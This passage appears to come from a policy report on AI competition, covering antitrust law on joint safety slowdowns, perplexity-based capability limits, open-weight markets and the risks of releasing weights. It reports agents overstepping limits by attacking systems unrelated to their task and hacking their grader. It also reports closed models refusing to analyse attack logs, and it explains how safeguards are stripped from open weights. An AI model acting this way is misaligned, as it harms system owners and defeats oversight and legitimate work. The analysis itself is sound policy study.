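Goldstein and Salib see little point in user cooperatives at present, because any profits paid to users would reduce the money available for the next model. They prefer taxes and ordinary regulation as ways to share the benefits of AI.

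### Equal access for competitors

Equal-access rules forbid a provider from treating some customers worse than others, but mostly leave prices alone. Ramzanali and Wheeler compare them to the duties that American law once placed on railways and later on telegraph and telephone companies. Under such rules, a model provider could not cut off a customer for competing with it, slow that customer's service, or use the customer's data to copy its product. Businesses paid more than $37 billion for access to models in 2025, three times as much as the year before, so the rules would affect a large market. The EU's Digital Markets Act already imposes similar rules on big online platforms, but the European Commission has decided not to extend it to generative AI services.

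Besanson offers a more detailed version called "Neutral Inference". It would apply only to companies that the authorities designate, and would give them four duties:

1. Give competing applications about the same speed and reliability as the provider's own.
2. Keep records that show why an assistant sent a user to one service instead of another.
3. Offer similar customers fair and reasonable terms, and don't punish those who also use a rival.
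4. When only some customers can use the best model, publish the reason, include everyone with a comparable need, and say what must happen before wider release.

The last duty covers conflicts between safety and equal access. A safety regulator may want only trusted organisations to have a model with dangerous hacking skills, but an equal-access rule would normally require the provider to sell it to everyone. Besanson would presume that a restriction is legitimate if the provider meets all the conditions in the fourth duty. A provider that gave the model to its partners but refused a rival with the same defensive need would have to explain the refusal.

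To designate a company, the authorities would have to find that other businesses depend on its AI, that it competes with those businesses, that it discriminates against them, and that switching is expensive. Besanson concludes that Google and OpenAI meet all four tests, but infers the discrimination from the paper's model and leaves direct measurement of service quality to future research. The authorities would need those measurements before they acted.

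The paper's estimate of the harm is also rough. It puts the current loss at $35 billion to $95 billion a year, based largely on a judgement about how much each user loses. The central estimate is $66 billion, including $45 billion for Google, but five billion Google users at the stated $12 each would come to $60 billion.

Besanson rejects cost-based price controls for the same reason as Goldstein and Salib, and would break companies up only as a last resort. Even perfectly equal treatment is undesirable in the economic model, because a provider invests more when it can treat its own applications somewhat better. Equal access is therefore a more modest intervention than utility regulation. It protects companies that build applications but may do little for rival model companies, because fewer start-ups will try a new provider's model if they can count on good service from the leader.

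### Supervising one company or several

A single provider would be easier to inspect. If a government had 200 qualified evaluators, it could put all of them in one company or 40 in each of five. With one company, it would also have only one set of computer systems and safety procedures to learn.

A regulator learns a lot by comparing companies. If one provider claims that a safety test would take a year, but a competitor did it in a month, the regulator has good reason to doubt the claim. The economist Andrei Shleifer described in 1985 how regulators could use such comparisons to set prices, an idea he called yardstick competition. England's water companies are local monopolies, but their regulator can compare one region's costs with another's. British law provides for special scrutiny of mergers between them, partly because each merger leaves the regulator with one fewer company to compare.

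A monopolist also has more reason to lobby. Suppose a weaker rule would save the industry $100 million, and a successful campaign for it costs $30 million. Each of five equal companies would save $20 million, so none would pay for the campaign alone. A monopolist would gain $70 million after paying for it. Five companies could split the cost through a trade association, but as the Massachusetts bills show, they may want different rules.

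Private auditors would be in an especially weak position if there were only one frontier developer. The July FRONTIER text forbids an auditor and a large developer to have a financial interest in each other, but the developer may still pay for the audit. An auditor with five clients can risk annoying one of them, but an auditor that depended on a single developer might lose its whole business by reporting honestly. Government evaluators of the kind the SAFE AI Act proposes would avoid this problem, though some might hope for a job at the company they inspect, and there would be no other frontier lab to hire them.

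A regulator's threat to block a model is also more believable when customers have alternatives. If the regulator suspends one of five providers, a hospital can move its most urgent work to another, but suspending the only provider would cut off every hospital and ministry that depends on frontier AI at once, and possibly the regulator itself. A sole provider would know this, and could take risks that it would avoid if the government could manage without it.

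## Can rival labs cooperate on safety without becoming a cartel?

Competing labs may all want to slow down, but none wants to be the only one that does. They could agree to slow down together, but competition regulators and courts are deeply suspicious of agreements between competitors to produce less or release products later.

Suppose two labs each spend $4 billion a year on training, mainly to keep up with each other. Their models improve equally fast, so neither wins customers from the other. If they agreed to halve this spending, each would save $2 billion a year, and their customers would wait longer for better models. The labs would save this money whether or not the agreement made anyone safer, so a court couldn't easily tell if it was a safety pact or a cartel.

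### What the law allows

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, bans agreements in restraint of trade. As Felstead (2025) explains in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, courts usually apply one of two tests. They treat agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or restrict output as illegal per se, so a good reason is no defence. They judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits for competition against the harm.

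Much safety cooperation would probably pass the second test. Labs can test each other's models for dangerous behaviour, share reports of accidents and near misses, and develop common safety evaluations. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models. The risk rises if labs also exchange release dates or planned prices, because each then knows when it can safely compete less hard. A minimum price for the safest models would be price fixing, even if the labs spent the extra money on safety research.

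Joint delays and caps on capability carry much more legal risk. Felstead considers a scheme that Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed in 2023, in which a lab stops work on any model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and the other labs stop work on similar models. The risk depends on how the pause comes about.

| How the pause comes about | Risk under competition law |
|---|---|
| Each lab decides for itself, under public pressure | Low, because the labs have agreed nothing |
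| The labs sign a contract to pause together | High, because a court may see a plain restriction of output |
| Each lab hires the same auditor and promises to pause if any lab's model fails | Uncertain, though independent and objective tests might persuade a court to apply the rule of reason |
| A law requires the pause | None |

Federal agencies, state attorneys general and private customers can all sue, and customers can win three times what they lost. If an illegal pause cost subscribers $100 million, the labs could owe them $300 million. Fear of being sued may deter labs even from cooperation that a court would allow.

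An antitrust safe harbour shields specified cooperation between competitors from competition law. Since 2015, American companies have had one for sharing information about cyberattacks, and Felstead supports a similar one for the risks of frontier models. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to judge joint research under the rule of reason, which means weighing its effects on competition, and can limit damages to the actual loss. Its protection doesn't cover restrictions on output, so Felstead suggests amending it to cover pauses that respond to a specific danger, last a limited time and are open to review.

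Regulators could also publish guidance. In December 2024 they withdrew their old guidelines on cooperation between competitors, which presumed that collaborations with at most 20 per cent of a market were lawful. That presumption would be little use to the leading labs. Regulators opened an inquiry into the subject in February 2026, and the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, argued in a comment that they should ask whether a collaboration is likely to hurt consumers, for example by restricting output or suppressing innovation. But guidance can't stop a private customer from suing.

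### The requests of summer and autumn 2026

On 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) counted 1,324 signatories, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter as companies, according to *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (Mowshowitz). *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) describes the tools as something to use if slowing down ever became necessary; the signatories did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

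*AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026) reports that Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff proposed a narrow antitrust exemption that month for labs that share information about threats. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had also secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill earlier in the year. An exemption for sharing information about threats would protect cooperation that already carried fairly little antitrust risk, but it would not protect a joint slowdown.

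In September, Amodei (2026) called for such a slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, for two reasons. First, AI had advanced much faster since the summer because it was increasingly helping to build its successors. Second, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems, including some unrelated to their task, in an incident involving the model library Hugging Face. He feared that a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months.

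Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Anthropic promised to do this regardless of what its rivals did. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Training would continue throughout, but companies would spend more time making their models safe. He acknowledged that parts of the second step were "legally challenging" and would need government support.

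OpenAI asked Congress whether a coordinated slowdown would break competition law, according to *OpenAI Says AI Safety Coordination Could Collide With Antitrust Law* (Abdullahi, 2026). Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let them slow down together. The Trump administration called this "moat-digging", meaning that the exemption would help keep competitors out.

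Cooperating on safety carried a real legal risk. By 21 September, ABC15's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) had reported a suit claiming that the four companies had coordinated to slow AI development and might have harmed their paying subscribers. Similar public statements don't amount to an agreement, and a company may lawfully slow down by itself. Still, the suit came within ten days of Amodei's essay, and a lab's lawyers would now hesitate to let its executives discuss release dates with a rival.

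At the end of September, six AI companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump. It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

### Measuring capability by prediction

Labs that want to agree on a limit need something to measure. On 22 November, Pachocki (2026) proposed perplexity in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Perplexity is a measure of how well a model predicts text after pre-training, the first stage of its training.

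Suppose a model predicts the next three tokens of a text it has never seen, and gives the correct ones probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. These multiply to 1/64, and the cube root of 64 is 4, so the model's perplexity is 4. On average, it was as unsure as someone choosing between four equally likely tokens. A better model that gave each token a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2.

Researchers usually report the natural logarithm of perplexity, called the loss. OpenAI measures its models' loss on private code that it keeps out of their training. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, which is a perplexity of 2.7. OpenAI's models began to solve open mathematical problems at a loss of about 0.76, or a perplexity of 2.1.

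Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be. He wants developers to commit to shared limits "based on perplexity and other measurements" and not to cross the first one until their ability to understand and monitor AI has reached a specific milestone. One possible milestone is a successor to today's method of monitoring a model's written reasoning.

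A limit on perplexity doesn't loosen as training gets more efficient, unlike the computing-power thresholds in current laws. A METR employee makes a similar point in Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

But labs can't directly compare their perplexity scores. In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) points out that Anthropic divides words into more tokens than OpenAI does, which lowers its perplexity. If a model gives a word a probability of 1/4 and the word is a single token, the perplexity is 4. If the word is two tokens and the model gives each a probability of 1/2, the perplexity is 2, although the model predicted the word equally well. Labs could correct for this by measuring the loss per character. They would also need to test on the same text, since each lab now tests on its own code.

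### Anthropic's reply

On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published the company's loss figures. His *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit. Loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, which comes after pre-training. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists Kaplan's examples, which compare loss with Anthropic's index of capability.

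| Model | Loss after pre-training | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.90 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, even though o3 was more capable.

A lab could also game the measure. According to oaoage, it can change its score by reorganising its training or formatting the test differently. If a limit covered only pre-training, labs would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous. This worry is serious because reinforcement learning strengthens any behaviour that scores well, which sometimes includes cheating. In the Hugging Face incident, the agents tried to hack the program that graded them.

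Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much progress would continue under a cap. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity, capability rose 52 per cent as fast as it did at the open-weight frontier (plausible range 35 to 75 per cent). If the same held for the leading labs, progress that normally takes 12 months would take about 23 months under a cap (range 16 to 34). Ivanov doubts that the figure applies directly to closed models. The real delay could well be shorter, because labs would work harder on everything the cap didn't cover.

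Kaplan would combine several measures, including overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. The combination would be harder to game, but labs would have more to argue about when one measure crosses its limit and the others do not.

### What a sound agreement would need

An agreement would need outside verification, because a lab that suspected its rivals of cheating would have a strong reason to cheat too. On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that OpenAI had paused the training and evaluation of its top models in September, at a real competitive disadvantage. But The Rupture Brief notes that their essay names no outside verifier, and each lab would measure its own perplexity on its own code.

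Amodei's embedded evaluators, modeled on bank supervisors who work alongside a bank's employees, could help here. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* suggests that outsiders monitor how much of the company's research is done by AI, how well people oversee its agents, and how it divides up its computing power. Outside evaluators would also lower the legal risk. Each lab could give them its figures, and they could announce only whether it had crossed a limit, so rivals wouldn't have to exchange commercial secrets.

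The agreement would also have to include followers and foreign labs. If the leaders are six months ahead and stop for nine, a follower that hasn't signed will reach the limit after six months and can spend the next three pulling ahead. It would be wise to ask followers to sign early, because the limit won't constrain them until they reach it. Chinese labs are the hardest case, since an American court or agency has little power over them. Amodei wants coordination with China but would keep the export controls on chips. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he welcomes a new hotline for reporting incidents, which is a much smaller step than a shared limit.

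Finally, a public authority should oversee the limit, and the limit should have an end date. Pachocki's limit would last until the labs reached their milestone. If the labs decided for themselves when that had happened, they could declare success as soon as the limit became inconvenient. If they never reached the milestone, the limit could protect them from new competition indefinitely. A limit that expired after six months unless a regulator renewed it would avoid both problems.

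### Would the leaders gain from a limit?

Critics suspect that the labs want protection from competition as well as from the risks of AI. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption a ruse. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial pressure is dangerous, but notes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei, its chief executive, proposed slowing it down. Karpf asks why the industry should be allowed to regulate itself.

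A limit on how fast labs may advance would protect the leader far more than a ceiling on capability would. Suppose the leader scores 150 on some index of capability, a follower scores 140, and both gain 10 points a year. Under a ceiling of 155, the leader must stop after six months, and the follower catches up a year later. If both may gain only 5 points a year instead, the follower stays 10 points behind, which is now two years of progress instead of one. A ceiling still helps the leader somewhat, because a newcomer can match its product but can't win over its customers with a more capable one.

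For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a group of antitrust specialists about safety agreements between labs. Almost none wanted Congress to write a special exemption for them. The most common view was that existing law is adequate, with some guidance from regulators. One respondent said industries had a long history of using safety to justify anticompetitive standards. Another cited the Supreme Court's 1978 ruling against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had banned competitive bidding on the grounds that cheap engineering endangers the public.

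The government could set the limit itself, which is the best reply to the critics. Labs that slow down because a law requires it don't break competition law, and the limit would also bind American companies that refused to sign. Before Amodei's essay appeared, OpenAI had asked Congress for mandatory testing and independent assessment, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*. In November, Amodei proposed a law with speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

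The leading labs could still lobby for a limit that suits them, but they would have to do it where the labs behind them and customers can object. Timing is a bigger problem, because most of the SAFE AI draft, which allows such limits, would take effect 18 months after Congress passed it, while Amodei warned of swarms of agents in 6 to 12 months. A temporary safe harbour could apply until then if regulators approved each agreement and published its terms. Congress could also ask for something in return, such as the release of older models' weights.

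## What do open-weight models add to competition?

Anthropic decides who may sell access to Claude, but anyone with suitable computers can download DeepSeek's models and sell access to them. A host is a company that runs downloaded models for paying customers.

Suppose a host spends 40 cents to process a million tokens with an open-weight model, and the model's developer charges $1. One host can offer the same model for 80 cents and another for 60, until the price barely covers costs. Customers give up little by choosing the cheapest host, because all of them run the same weights, though some are faster or more reliable. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) found that the number of hosts had grown rapidly, mainly because of open models, and that these models cost 90 per cent less than closed ones of similar ability.

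Hosts also protect customers from price increases by the developer. On 16 August 2026, DeepSeek raised its list price for output to between 2.3 and 4.6 times its old level, which Mozilla counts as the first such rise for an open model. A customer who objected could look for another host with the same weights, which isn't possible when OpenAI raises a price.

Customers who run an open-weight model themselves gain privacy, control and a fallback if a provider refuses to serve them. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, Hugging Face asked commercial closed models to analyse the attack logs. The models refused on security grounds, so the company used open models on its own machines, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*.

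However, running a model takes money and skill. In Mozilla's survey, 79 per cent of developers used open models and 71 per cent used closed ones, but open models reached production 12 percentage points less often. Developers most often complained about computing costs, security and maintenance. Many small customers will therefore benefit from open weights mainly through companies that host the models for them.

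### How far behind are open models?

An open model limits what a closed provider can charge only for work that the open model can also do. Researchers usually measure how far an open model lags behind closed ones by how long ago the best closed model had the same score.

In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that open-weight models trailed the frontier in hacking skills by four to seven months, compared with six to ten for most of 2025. AISI gave models five attempts at each of 70 tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a program. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. AISI also had models attack a simulated company network, a job of 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far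 as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. The simulated networks had no active defenders, and the network result rests on fewer tests.

In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the gap had stayed about the same. Moonshot released its model in October, four months after the Claude model it matched, and released the weights in November.

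In May 2026, Epoch AI used a general index that combines many benchmarks to put open-weight models' average lag since January at four months. For cybersecurity alone, its October estimate was six to seven months, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. Epoch also gave six models eleven tasks from its own work, and the open-weight models struggled even with well-defined ones. The test was small, but it suggests that benchmark scores may overstate what open models can do.

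*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the most recent general estimate, using an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. On 3 December, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337. A closed model had first reached that level 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 177 days behind.

These estimates all measure past lags. The best closed model scored 368 on Raschka's index, and nobody knows how long an open model will take to match it. *How far behind are open models?* also points out that the first model to pass a given score has often been a little lucky. Benchmarks usually test more closed models than open ones, so this luck could make the lag look longer than it is.

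A larger error probably goes the other way and understates the lag, because the comparisons cover only models on public sale. Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) that both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones. If a lab uses a model internally for three months before selling it, a follower with a measured lag of three months is really six months behind. The extra lead doesn't affect today's prices, since customers can't buy the internal model. It matters much more if the lab is using that model to build the next one.

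### Prices and use

Open models can be far cheaper for the same work. On hacking tasks that both models solved every time, AISI paid $12.50 per task for Claude Opus 4.5 and an estimated 28 cents for DeepSeek V4-Pro. The saving was smaller with GLM-5.2, which cost $6.12 compared with $15.17 for Claude Opus 4.6.

On OpenRouter, the average price of a million paid tokens fell from 88 cents in early January 2026 to 14 cents in late November. The platform attributes 28 per cent of the fall to customers moving to cheaper open-weight models, and 33 per cent to customers reusing stored input, for which providers charge less. These figures come from OpenRouter's annual report, as summarised in 凤凰网科技's *OpenRouter年度报告：智能体吃掉79%的token* (2026).

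Customers were slow to take up these savings. Research by Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue, described by MIT Sloan, found that open models handled only 20 per cent of OpenRouter's tokens although they cost 87 per cent less to run. Nagle and Yue estimated that better choices of model could save customers about $25 billion a year. *State of AI* (2026), an earlier study of the same platform, found that a 10 per cent lower price was associated with only 0.5 to 0.7 per cent more use.

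By August 2026, eight of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter had open weights, and Chinese companies had built seven of those eight. In the week to 22 November, six Chinese models handled 111 trillion of the platform's 210 trillion tokens, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter*. China's share was therefore at least 53 per cent, since this count excludes its less popular models.

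American companies do better when measured by spending. The largest category of spending on OpenRouter is writing software to a given plan. *Chinas Große Sprachmodelle bauen ihren Vorsprung bei der API-Nutzung aus* (陈, 2026), an article on a Chinese state news site, reports that Claude Opus 5.5 took 22 per cent of that category and Kimi K3.1 Pro 10.1 per cent. Customers seem to use cheap open models for bulk work and pay more for closed ones when mistakes are expensive.

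OpenRouter is only a small part of the market. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that a single host, Fireworks, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day in August. That is more than 280 trillion a week, which exceeds OpenRouter's weekly total three months later. OpenRouter's figures leave out direct sales by the closed labs, which overstates the share of open models, and companies that run open models on their own machines, which understates it. It is therefore hard to tell which way the sample is biased.

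### Why companies release weights, and why they stop

A developer that publishes its weights gives competitors a product that may have cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train. This can still be profitable if the developer sells something else. Nvidia sells more chips when more companies run models. Alibaba publishes Qwen models and charges customers to run them in its cloud. By August 2026, outside developers had published more than 150,000 modified versions of Qwen. People who know a model family well are likely to choose it again.

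Governments can also encourage open-weight releases. UC Today's *Mozilla Report* describes a Chinese state directive that promotes open weights as a way to win users abroad and depend less on American platforms.

A lab that earns most of its money by selling access to its models has more to lose from releasing their weights, so companies often release weaker models and keep their best ones closed. OpenAI released the weights of the larger gpt-oss model two days before it launched GPT-5, which it kept closed. The gpt-oss model scored 141 on Epoch AI's index, and GPT-5 scored 150.

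| Company | What it does with its weights |
|---|---|
| Meta | Published Llama models through 2025, but offers Muse Spark, from April 2026, only through its own apps and an API |
| OpenAI | Published gpt-oss in August 2025 and keeps its flagship models closed |
| Google | Publishes its small Gemma models and keeps Gemini closed |
| Nvidia | Publishes its Nemotron models, with much of their training data |
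| Amazon | Published Ergo on 1 December 2026 |
| Alibaba | Publishes many Qwen models, but has kept some larger ones, such as Qwen3-Max, closed |
| Moonshot AI | Sells access to a new Kimi model first and publishes the weights some weeks later |
| DeepSeek and Z.ai | Publish the weights of leading models, such as V4-Pro and GLM-5.2 |

Moonshot's delay in releasing the weights is a compromise. The company is the only seller while the model is newest, but customers still get the weights before the model is out of date.

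### A model of the choice

*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) analyses how open a developer will choose to be. Its economic model has two periods and three companies. In the first period, an incumbent sells the only AI model to a deployer, which builds an application on it. In the second, an entrant offers a rival AI model at a low price, and the deployer decides whether to switch.

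The incumbent first sets a fee, w, which can be high or low, and a level of openness, η. Openness includes documentation and tools as well as weights. The deployer earns θ for each unit of use and decides how much effort, Q, to put into adapting the AI model. Its cost is cQ²/(1 + η), and use rises in step with effort, so its profit is highest when

Q = (1 + η)(θ − w) / 2c

A lower fee or more openness therefore leads to a better application and more use.

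But openness also makes it easier for the deployer to leave the incumbent. Whatever the incumbent publishes helps the deployer adapt the entrant's model, and divides the cost of adapting it by 1 + η. The deployer's experience helps only if the deployer stays, and divides the cost of staying by 1 + kQ, where k measures how much the deployer learns from use. If both companies charge the same in the second period, the deployer stays when kQ is at least as large as η.

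The table applies the formulas to one of the paper's examples, in which θ is 5, c is 1, the fee is 2.5 or 0.5, and openness can be at most 1.5.

| k | Incumbent's strategy | Fee | Openness | Deployer's effort in period 1 | Does the deployer stay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | "Harvest" | 2.5 | 1.50 | 3.1 | No |
| 0.20 | "Defend" | 2.5 | 0.33 | 1.7 | Yes |
| 0.26 | "Dominate" | 0.5 | 1.41 | 5.4 | Yes |

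If the deployer learns little, keeping the deployer would cost the incumbent too much, so the incumbent opens up fully and charges a high fee while it can. If the deployer learns more, the incumbent can keep it by restricting openness. If learning is stronger still, a low fee leads to so much use and experience that the deployer stays even though the incumbent is almost fully open.

If a government requires full openness when k is 0.26, the incumbent can no longer keep the deployer. It then has no reason to charge a low fee, so it raises the fee to 2.5. The deployer's effort falls from 5.4 to 3.1 in the first period, then rises slightly in the second, from 13.6 to 14.1, because the entrant's model is easier to adapt. Total welfare, meaning the companies' profits plus the benefit to users, falls by about 3 per cent. Xu and colleagues call this an openness trap.

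In this example, the trap occurs only in the top 4 per cent of the values of k that the model allows. At a k of 0.25, the same rule raises welfare by about 6 per cent. The trap can also disappear if the deployer's experience is useful with other AI models, which shared standards make more likely. The result is a good reason to check how a disclosure rule will affect prices, but a weak argument against disclosure in general.

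Subsidies can backfire in a similar way. In another example, the government pays the deployer 0.5 for each unit of use. For some values of k, the incumbent responds by raising its fee from 0.8 to 2.5, so the deployer pays 2.0 after the subsidy, up from 0.8. For lower values of k, a subsidy can make the incumbent more open and leave both developers, the deployer and users better off. A merger between the incumbent and the deployer removes the fee but shuts out the entrant. The merger helps users when learning is strong and can hurt them when learning is weak.

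Xu and colleagues assume that the incumbent sets the price of access however open its model is. This fits a company that publishes documentation, or one whose customers all use its own cloud. But if full openness means weights that anyone may host, other hosts would undercut a fee of 2.5, and both the "Harvest" strategy and the trap would become much less likely. They also assume that the two AI models are about equally capable, so their results apply less well when the open one is several months behind.

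### Learning from the leader's answers

Distillation, training one model on the outputs of another, helps followers keep the lag short. A follower sends a stronger model many questions, keeps the good answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. Because the follower trains only on successful outputs, it doesn't have to repeat the thousands of failed attempts the leader may have needed to teach its model the same skill.

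A million answers from the leader's model, at 2,000 tokens each, cost only $20,000 at $10 per million tokens. The follower still has to train a capable model to learn from them, and it can't start collecting them until the leader's model is available. A lab that delays a release therefore also delays the followers that copy it.

White House adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of using distillation to copy an American model when it built Kimi K3, according to Lichtenberg's *Jensen Huang just used his first ever X post* (2026). On 8 September, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" copying, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026).

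Chinese officials had already defended distillation as a standard technique in talks with the Americans in July, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). Many developers do use it, and it isn't illegal in itself. But OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use their models' outputs to build competing models, so a company that distills a competitor from them may break its contract.

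The two sides also disagree about how much distillation matters. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have come closer to American ones. Two people who know the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Kimi K3 went straight to first place in a public ranking of models that build websites, ahead of the American models it might have copied, so it probably didn't learn that skill from their answers alone.

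### The July letter

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and it was soon among the most capable models in the world. On 24 July, while Washington debated whether to restrict Chinese open-weight models, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Palantir and about twenty other companies published an open letter. Google and OpenAI signed over the following weekend. By 3 August the letter had more than 270 signatories, not including Anthropic. Mozilla reports that the US government considered a ban and decided against it.

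Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a signed statement, argues that open weights let many organisations build on advanced models without training their own. The signatories say this creates competition among model developers and "across cloud chips, applications, and services", and lets customers avoid depending on one provider and keep the knowledge they build up. They ask the government to avoid "premature restrictions", give start-ups and researchers more computing power, and fund shared datasets and tests. They also defend distillation as a normal technique and want narrower laws against unlawful copying of closed models.

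Most of the companies that signed the letter supporting open-weight models would profit from them. Nvidia and AMD sell chips, Microsoft and Amazon rent out servers, Fireworks AI hosts open models, and companies such as Notion and Uber would like to pay less for AI. OpenAI and Google have less obvious reasons to sign, but the letter doesn't commit them to publish anything. Anthropic earns its money from closed models, and its CEO, Dario Amodei, also worries that nobody can recall dangerous weights once they are released. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of AI programming tools, calls the letter "vendor-interested advocacy rather than evidence".

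The evidence supports part of the argument. Open weights have brought many new hosts into the market and given customers much cheaper models for routine work. A ban on Chinese weights would have weakened this competition considerably. By Raschka's measure, the best open model available to Americans in December would have been six months behind the frontier instead of three.

The claim that open weights increase competition is much weaker for chips and cloud computing, because the hosts still depend on the same few suppliers. Akimitsu cites Widder and colleagues (2024), who argue that talk of open models obscures how concentrated computing infrastructure is. Open weights may even strengthen the companies that own this infrastructure, because cheaper models increase demand for servers and chips.

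Competition between hosts also does little to pay for the next model. If a licence allows free commercial use, the developer earns nothing when another company hosts its weights. Strong open models therefore depend on companies with other income, patient investors or governments, and Meta's change of course shows how quickly a large supporter can leave. The public computing power requested in the letter would help more directly than avoiding restrictions would.

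## How much risk does releasing weights add?

A company that runs its own model can strengthen the safeguards, watch for misuse and, in an emergency, switch the model off. It can do none of this for people who have downloaded the weights.

### What a developer gives up

Most developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone who has the weights can undo that training. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* reports that this takes little skill or money, and that Hugging Face's library already offers thousands of open models whose safeguards someone has deliberately removed. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the American government, found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was possibly harder to trick than other Chinese open-weight models. But CAISI also notes that people who run an open-weight model themselves can get around its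 safeguards, however robust they are.

Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai trained its next model, GLM-5.3, to reject malicious tasks and added systems that screen risky requests and monitor the model's work. The screening and monitoring happen outside the model, so someone who runs the weights on a private server can leave them out.

Monitoring makes imperfect safeguards much more useful. Suppose a safeguard fails on 1 per cent of attempts, and each attempt is independent. If the provider closes an account after ten suspicious requests, an attacker has a 9.6 per cent chance of getting through before losing the account. On a private server nobody monitors the attempts, so an attacker can try 500 times and have a 99.3 per cent chance of getting through.

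Closed models are misused too. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes how, between December 2025 and August 2026, the company disrupted attempts to use Claude for hacking, fraud, surveillance and other harms. The report covers only the cases Anthropic noticed, but no developer could compile such a list for a model that people run privately. According to a speaker in *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, the Internet Watch Foundation has observed that people who make sexual abuse images of children prefer open models because they work offline and nobody moderates them.

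A developer also can't reverse a release. If Anthropic finds that Claude helps with something dangerous, it can change or withdraw Claude for everyone. Z.ai can delete its own copy of GLM-5.3, but not the copies on other people's machines. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) concludes that current rules are not equipped for this. People may find better ways to use a model after its release, so one that passed every test in March could be more dangerous by December, and its developer could not change or withdraw it.

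### Compared with what?

Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds to the risk from existing models and tools. Estimating it requires comparing the new model with the open models people already have, the closed models they can use, and ordinary tools such as search engines and hacking software.

Suppose criminals break into 20 hospitals a year with ordinary tools and another 10 with the help of closed models, whose providers catch most misuse. A developer is about to release a model that would raise the total to 80.

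| Other open models | Break-ins next year without the release | With the release | Added by the release |
|---|---|---|---|
| None as capable | 30 | 80 | 50 |
| An equal one is already available | 80 | 80 | 0 |
| An equal one will arrive in four months | 63 | 80 | 17 |

The same model adds 50 break-ins if it is the first of its kind and none if criminals already have an equal one. If they would have gotten an equal one four months later anyway, the release adds only four months' worth of extra break-ins.

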